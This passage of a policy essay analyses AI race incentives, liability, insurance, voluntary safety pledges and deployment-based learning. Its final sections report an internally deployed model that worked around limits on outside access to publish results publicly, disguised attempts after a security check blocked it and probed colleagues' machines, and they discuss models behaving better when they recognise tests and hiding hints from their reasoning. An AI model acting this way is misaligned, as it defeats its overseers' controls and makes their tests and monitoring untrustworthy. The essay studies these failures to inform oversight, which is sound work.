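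Enmity raises the risk because teams will accept more danger to stop a rival they dislike. Less obviously, teams can also take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are than when they know nothing. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to try to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

The percentages come from invented inputs, so they aren't forecasts about real companies. The direction of the results also depends on the assumptions, above all the minus sign in *c* − *s*, which treats all safety work as lowering a team's score. But some safety work raises it. Developers had to make chatbots follow instructions before many people would pay for them, and competing teams will do work like that without outside pressure. The minus sign does fit precautions that customers never see, such as an extra month of testing for a rare disaster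 or a decision not to use a risky model inside the company. The model is therefore a better guide to catastrophes than to everyday reliability.

The 2013 model is also a single contest in which no one can respond to a rival's moves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and a leader will stop until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risks, both racing and restraint can be stable.

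These firms care only about profit, so their restraint counts in favour of the default. But the risk has to be high before profit alone makes them hold back. Suppose that racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, that safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, and that the risk is constant once they have outpaced that research. If they keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year. Racing together then earns them more unless the yearly risk of disaster is above 5%. In Jones's calculation for society as a whole, a 2% yearly risk of extinction was too high at the same rate of growth. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms would hold back more readily if they bore some of society's losses, as liability is meant to ensure.

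They also reach a different conclusion about information. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Real developers watch and respond to one another's releases, so this model is probably the better guide to whether openness would help, although it has only two firms and leaves out much of the competition.

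People seem to behave roughly as the models suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a behavioural study from 2026, found that players in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and that they also reacted to their opponent's last move. Players in an experiment have far less at stake than a company's board, so the result supports the direction of the effect but is little evidence of its size.

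### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this "race to the top" is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages rivals to match them, and detailed public analyses of risk improve outside scrutiny.

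Amodei gives an example from hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When one of these candidates accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

If he is right, this gets around one of the market's main weaknesses. A catastrophe may be years away, but a company notices right away when it loses a researcher. But the evidence is his own recollection, and greater interest in a practice is not the same as adopting it. The method can also work only for practices that candidates know about and value.

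Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December 2026 that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and that this leads others to join both races. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate, so getting everyone to match it sooner does not seem to him worth encouraging a race to superintelligence. He likes the hiring tactic but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much that practice matters to recruits.

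*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why speed adds risk. It uses a model by Carlsmith in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range that safety researchers know how to handle. Faster competition leaves researchers less time with systems at each level before stronger ones arrive. If competition cut the gap between generations of models from twelve months to six, safety researchers would need to work twice as fast to make the same progress with each generation.

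Amodei acknowledges that the strategy is more powerful for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. This weakens the case for leading, since a company close behind could keep part of the influence and put less pressure on everyone else. Nobody has measured how much safety practice has spread because of Anthropic or how much time the field has lost, so the net effect is unknown.

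### What courts can add

A victim does not have to be a customer to sue, so liability can cover some of the harms that markets miss. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that following common practice is not always a defence in the United States. In a 1932 case, cargo was lost because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

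By the same reasoning, a court could use a voluntary standard, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to decide what reasonable care requires, so developers who ignore such a standard may run a legal risk. Victims still need evidence, and Kierans and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how developers test their models. The European Union abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

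Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, so no one has to prove it was careless. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes this rule for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, which would reduce litigation and make one party clearly responsible for prevention. Trout would also cap the developer's liability and require insurance.

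Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect from a developer. If lawmakers cap liability well above what the company could pay by itself and make it insure the difference, the company pays for more of its risk than before. Trout guesses that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce the amount of AI development without making it more careful. Even $200 billion is ten times the insurance he later thought one company could obtain, so someone other than commercial insurers would have to cover most of it.

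Amodei prefers to keep liability based on fault. Mowshowitz quotes and endorses a passage in which Amodei says that complying with new AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can turn the risk of a future accident into a yearly expense. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1% yearly risk of causing a $20 billion accident. Without insurance, it can lose only its $5 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. If it were insured for the full $20 billion, a premium that just covered the expected claims would be $200 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk would save the developer $25 million a year without insurance and $100 million a year with it.

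The larger saving depends on the insurer seeing the precaution and lowering the premium. If it doesn't, the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer will now pay for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues in his 2025 paper that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for bad practices, refuse to cover it, or pay for safety research. They can also fail, by underpricing risks to win business or by encouraging clients to meet formal requirements without becoming safer.

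Trout expects insurance to work best for rare catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, where markets provide the least discipline. Insurers have no long record of claims for such events, so they have to study how accidents could happen and monitor their clients. The industry also needs a check on optimism because the boldest company tends to win, and a yearly premium makes it more expensive to underestimate a risk. Competing insurers would have little reason to pay for research that their rivals could copy. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual, owned by its members. The law would require catastrophe cover and bar developers from using a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only its owner.

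Trout does not expect this to happen by default. He works for an AI underwriting company, so he has a professional interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the paper.

Trout's main precedent is American nuclear power. Insurers pool their money in American Nuclear Insurers, the only provider of liability cover for harm to outsiders. It sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that makes its own inspections. According to Trout, the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing ignored warnings to the board and the federal regulator.

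The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the US nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain. Kierans and colleagues observe that this limits what victims receive without reducing the possible damage. Inspections alone also do little to guarantee safety. Kierans and colleagues describe how, until the Fukushima disaster of 2011, officials and companies in Japan's nuclear industry complied with formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts.

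The comparison with AI is imperfect in other ways. An inspector's knowledge of a reactor stays useful because the reactor runs for decades and engineers understand how it could melt down. Developers replace their leading AI models within months, and nobody understands as well how one would escape control. Trout himself says the American nuclear industry regulated itself well partly because it faced a constant threat of government action.

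Insurance in late 2025 was far from this model. Trout reports that ordinary policies probably covered most of the small harms AI had caused, such as false statements and copyright violations, though insurers were starting to exclude AI. Policies almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payment for any one claim. The economy was therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

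### When nobody can pay or sue

Compulsory insurance cannot cover the largest possible losses. A $20 billion policy would cover 0.04% of a $50 trillion loss. Even if victims received the entire surplus of US property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, and all the assets of a developer worth $1 trillion, they would recover about 4% of that loss. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

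Trout answers that precautions against insurable disasters will also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones, to the extent that the two have common causes. Better security against a model copying itself to outside servers might well reduce both risks. But a system that behaved well until it could defeat any response, as in Karnofsky's story, would cause no smaller accident to insure against, and its clean record might even lower its developer's premium.

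Two proposals would make developers pay for the extreme risk in advance. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for punitive damages after survivable accidents that could have been far worse. If such an accident is 1,000 times as likely as the $50 trillion catastrophe it resembles, adding $50 billion to each award would cover the catastrophe's expected cost. Trout suggests that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium, which would amount to a tax on dangerous work.

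Both could make a developer pay while it still exists and can change course, but both need a court or an agency to decide how likely the catastrophe is. For a $50 trillion loss, the yearly premium would be $50 billion at an annual risk of 0.1% and $500 billion at 1%, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of ten.

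## How voluntary safety promises have held up

A developer can promise to guard against a danger even when customers, courts and insurers put no financial pressure on it to do so. Frontier developers have made many such promises since 2023, mostly with no penalty for breaking them. Companies in older industries made similar promises decades earlier, so researchers have had time to measure whether those companies behaved better than ones that made no promises.

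### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, and one of its codes called for continuing reductions in pollution.

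Each company set its own targets and reported on its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member that persistently fell short, but a decade later it had never expelled one. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether such a programme could work. It might work because executives who meet regularly can embarrass a laggard, companies can come to see pollution as their own responsibility, and those with good methods can teach the others. But a careless company could join for the reputation and change nothing. Outsiders would then find that company harder to single out, because it had made the same promises as everyone else.

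King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that manufacturers must report to the US government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

The industry's total emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half, but members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than expected had also been more likely to join. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at their earlier pace. None of King and Lenox's tests showed that membership improved companies' performance. The evidence that it worsened performance is weak, because the gap was no longer statistically significant once they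 controlled for lasting differences between firms.

Firms that join a programme may differ from the rest in ways researchers cannot see. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger address this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the working-paper version of their 2013 article, by looking at regulatory pressure on a company's other plants. If New Jersey officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, but that pressure does not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. A later change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is therefore more likely to come from the programme. The method would fail if cleaner technology spread from one plant to the other.

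The study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners took part did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, taking part raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, more than the average plant's 6% annual decline.

Responsible Care seems to have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that participation improved safety. The difference is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas emissions mostly harm other people. An AI model that helped a stranger build a weapon would also mostly harm people outside the company.

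The programme did eventually require independent certification, starting in 2005, 16 years after it began, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had helped the programme improve. That work was possible only because the law already required every plant, member or not, to report its emissions. No such public record exists for the dangerous behaviour of AI models.

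### Why the nuclear operators did better

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is also voluntary. US operators founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company licensed to run a commercial US nuclear plant belongs to it. Like the chemical companies, the operators had a shared reputation to repair and agreed on common standards. INPO differs from Responsible Care mainly in what happens after a company joins. Its warnings once led to a utility's two top executives losing their jobs.

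INPO describes its methods in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Inspectors visit each plant about every two years, and the teams include staff from other operators, who can recognise a badly run control room. INPO expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. After an evaluation, the operator receives a written report and an overall numerical rating.

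The operators' mutual insurer receives the report, and a poor result affects the operator's insurance rates. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. If an operator breaks federal rules and fails to report it, INPO must make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out. King and Lenox record two cases in which INPO gave the NRC its own assessment, one of which ended in a shutdown order. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people who understand the business but don't belong to it.

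It also helped that there were few operators and that government regulation limited competition, so a careful operator was less likely to lose business to a careless one. Safety also saved money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

Camacho writes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, and the NRC's chair told him that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But nobody knows how much of the safety record is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The case for INPO is therefore based on a plausible mechanism and a good record, without the kind of measured comparisons that support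 the case against the early Responsible Care program.

INPO may now be losing influence over new reactor companies. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. Several said they might join later, and Oklo hoped to do so that year. The NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. But self-regulation has worked partly because of the regulator's oversight, which these plans would reduce.

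### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have employees and outsiders probe their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to protect model weights from theft and to report publicly on what their systems could do. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to new models that only matched existing ones.

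*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. Two people independently scored each of the 16 companies on what it had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%.

| Company | Share of the 30 tests met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
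| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Average of the other ten | 41% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of about 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with its scores for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise the models.

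A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and apart from public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose their work. A company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Some high scores are also weak evidence that a company kept its promises. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made sound and images, partly because those with no models of that kind passed automatically. Meta's work with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

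Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The early signers scored higher than the later ones, 69% against 45%, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, whereas Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could compare members with similar non-members. The Wang study therefore shows how much the public can verify, but not whether the promises changed what the companies did.

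### Promises to stop

Testing a model or publishing a report is a small burden for a developer compared with giving up a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. They also promised to publish their plans before the next summit, in February 2025. Many published plans, although some missed the deadline. Each company chose its own limits, much as the chemical companies had chosen their own targets.

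The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, assesses developers' overall practice in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies from A to F in six areas, using 35 indicators drawn from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that surpasses human abilities.

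These grades reflect what the panel considers adequate, so a company could keep every promise and still get a low grade. Experts who think nobody can yet control transformative AI will give every company low grades. The index is more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether any of them has kept its promises.

Anthropic's pledge to pause is a clearer test, because the company changed it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied its safety measures to its models' capabilities. If the models became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new version added regular risk reports and a published plan for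 improving safety.

Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Models of competition predict this race dynamic, and Anthropic may well be right about it. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have made the same argument against pausing alone then.

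Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, read the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities. If he is right, Anthropic relaxed the pledge as the need for it was growing. The public record also fits a harsher reading, that the pledge earned Anthropic trust, recruits and goodwill for more than two years and the company withdrew it before it became burdensome.

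If every developer adopted the new condition, only a clear leader would ever have to pause, and there may be no clear leader when the top companies are a few months apart. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay in November 2026 without any such promise, but that is little evidence of whether it would accept a much longer delay.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which made commitments in 2023, are not on the list.

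The Accord describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
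- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The 2023 commitments had no equivalent of the last three layers, so the Accord partly answers the main criticism by Wang and colleagues. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

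On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

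The dates make the Accord easier to check than most earlier promises, because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor, though they will find it harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Auditors could be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to apply, which the companies will write themselves. Compared with INPO, the Accord has outside inspection but no insurer who raises the price after a bad report and no duty to tell a regulator. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the company's own board, and the Accord provides no next step if the board does nothing.

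### From promise to law

Defenders of voluntary safety promises argue that a promise gives a company a reason to hire people and develop methods, and that lawmakers can later require everyone to do what the best companies already do. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that such schemes use frontier developers' expertise and money. If officials had to write detailed rules before anyone had tried to test a frontier model, they would probably write bad ones.

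Voluntary safety measures have to some extent become part of formal regulation. AI developers began publishing plans for managing catastrophic risks voluntarily, and in 2025 California made such plans compulsory for the largest developers. In the nuclear industry, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission official told Camacho that the commission has in effect delegated some of its authority over operator training to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists the 2023 commitments and government testing before release among the "building blocks" of a future national system. OpenAI has an interest in a system built from things it already does, but the testing arrangements exist and a law could use them.

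Voluntary promises can also survive a government that opposes regulation. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments companies had made to Biden's White House remained in place. The 2026 Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

A promise can also take the place of a law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a researcher who used the chemical association's confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to prevent regulation. Trump has resisted new safety rules for AI and said, when he signed the Accord, that AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from his June order for a voluntary scheme in which the government would examine frontier models before release.

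The defence is therefore strongest for practices that companies can adopt cheaply and regulators can copy, such as testing methods, incident reports and published plans. It is much weaker for a promise to give up a valuable model. Lawmakers can adopt a test that a company has used for three years, but no company has yet made a long, costly pause for them to learn from. The chemical industry also had 16 years to move from self-assessment to compulsory outside checks, whereas AI developers now replace their leading models within months.

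## How developers learn from deployment, and where that learning fails

Regulators find it hard to keep up with companies that replace their leading models every few months. Developers see an advantage in this pace, because each new model is a chance to correct the last one. Using a model can reveal dangers that no insurer has priced and no company has promised to prevent, so incremental management depends heavily on these corrections.

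### The case for learning by release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, gives the clearest version of the argument. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. The only way to prepare for such a jump is to treat current systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as one point in the series. If each system resembles the one before it, developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one, and a developer that holds a model back loses information it needs. Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adjust.

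When OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers in 2020, it had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation and malicious software. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model, often in ways it had not expected, such as advertising dubious medical products. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study found that the limits made little difference to how often users broke the rules.

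OpenAI's 2025 statement warns against assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will produce aligned systems without special effort. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case OpenAI might limit access to trusted users or release only the model's outputs.

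The statement uses GPT-2 as its example of the old approach. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, released a partial version and published the rest months later. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the first author of the 2022 article, took part in those decisions and rejects the statement's account of them. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment, since it released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that nobody based the decision on a belief in sudden jumps.

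He worried more about the burden of proof. If a company remembers GPT-2 as a case of needless caution, people who raise concerns may need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acts. Developers who learn from deployment get much of their evidence after release, so a developer that required overwhelming evidence of danger before withholding a model would release almost everything.

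The fact that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless doesn't mean the caution was a mistake. Mowshowitz points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the purpose of releasing a model in steps is to find out whether it is harmless while the developer can still switch it off. He supports iterative deployment for current models, as long as developers also use it to work out when to stop.

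### How much time slow adoption gives

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to expect enough time for correction. They argue that a new AI method changes society only after companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products. Electricity, for example, brought little measured productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories.

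Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous, because a system has to perform reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could do anything worse.

Their evidence on everyday use came from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Newer figures come mostly from two surveys. In one, the US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the results for businesses as a whole and for the health sector, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives averages by company size. In the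 other, used in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming), workers estimate how much time they save.

| United States | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses using AI | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) | Kent Applied |
| Health and social care businesses using AI | 18.1% (November 2025) | 27.6% (early October 2026) | Kent Applied |
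| Businesses with at least 250 employees using AI | about 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) | Willison |
| Share of all work hours that generative AI saves | 1.6% (early 2025) | 2.2% (early 2026) | Bick and colleagues |

AI adoption is speeding up. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17–20% of businesses between December and early May, so most of the rise to 24.6% came after that. The increase in health care was larger than average, but this doesn't necessarily contradict a theory that predicts caution in high-stakes fields, because the survey counts any use of AI. A clinic that uses it to transcribe dictated notes counts the same as one that lets it choose treatments.

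AI use is still shallow. Generative AI saves 2.2% of work hours, or about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

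The figures therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor more on how deeply AI has entered ordinary work than on how slowly it is spreading. They allow that regulators could be too late to act if adoption is very rapid. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Such self-improvement would happen inside a few companies, where the average American firm's habits have little influence.

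### One complete cycle

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a cycle that took place before a model had any customers. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave it a limited internal release and monitored its use.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to share its results only inside the company, but it spent an hour finding a way around the limits on outside access and published the results on a public website. In another, a security check blocked it from recovering other systems' private answers to a problem, so it disguised its next attempt. OpenAI's tests before release had not captured this behaviour.

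After detecting the failures, OpenAI paused access and looked for causes. Its controls checked actions one at a time, so a series of steps that each looked acceptable could produce something nobody would have approved. Its models were also worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI then trained the model to remember its instructions better and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it or alert the user.

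OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones had, and the company judged those they missed low in severity. It restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

OpenAI acted on the results of the tests and monitoring, which separates this case from passive reliance. It stopped using a valuable model after failures that had apparently done little harm, rather than waiting for the overwhelming evidence that Brundage feared it would demand.

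The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay and describes no outside check of it. It also acknowledges that a model may not attempt the same misbehaviour twice, so some of the improvement could be luck. In one of the "low-severity" failures, a model explored other machines without good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees.

A few weeks without incident also reveal little about rare failures. If a model completes 1,000 runs without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 3,000 serious failures, so a wider release can expose problems that a small one was very unlikely to show.

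### Five conditions

The cycle of release, failure and repair works only if failures are:

- **Survivable:** people can still respond afterwards.
- **Visible:** somebody notices.
- **Diagnosable:** developers can find the cause.
- **Informative:** the cause reveals something about the next system.
- **Slower than the repair:** the fix arrives before the damage spreads or something worse happens.

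The risk that remains under the default is *p*(1 − *wr*), where *w* is the probability of a warning, meaning a failure that is survivable, visible and informative, and *r* is the probability of diagnosis and timely repair. If each of these five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, *w* is 0.73 and *r* is 0.81, so correction removes about 59% of the danger. To remove 81%, each condition would have to hold about 96% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, but a developer can be good at every step and still leave much of the danger in place.

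### Failures that stay hidden

Testing can miss a fault if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

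Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

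A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort a developer's statistics. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real sessions and unrecognised tests, but in only 0.5% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 1.4%. If the next version recognises 98% of them, the measured rate will fall to about 0.6%, even if behaviour in real use hasn't changed. The decline in incidents in Karnofsky's story could mislead everyone in the same way.

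Evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test) gives developers a reason to watch real use more closely, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Real work contains fewer signs of a test, and developers can use real sessions to build more convincing tests. But monitoring can also miss problems, especially outside the developer's own offices. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that some workers use AI even when their firm has not adopted it, and an employer is unlikely to report failures in a tool it doesn't know its staff are using.

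### Finding the cause

Investigators can find the cause of a failure even in a complicated system. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had spotted the sepsis first. Once investigators knew this, they could explain the good test results.

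OpenAI had an easier task with its long-running model because the model wrote, both in comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the security check. Developers cannot count on such disclosure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

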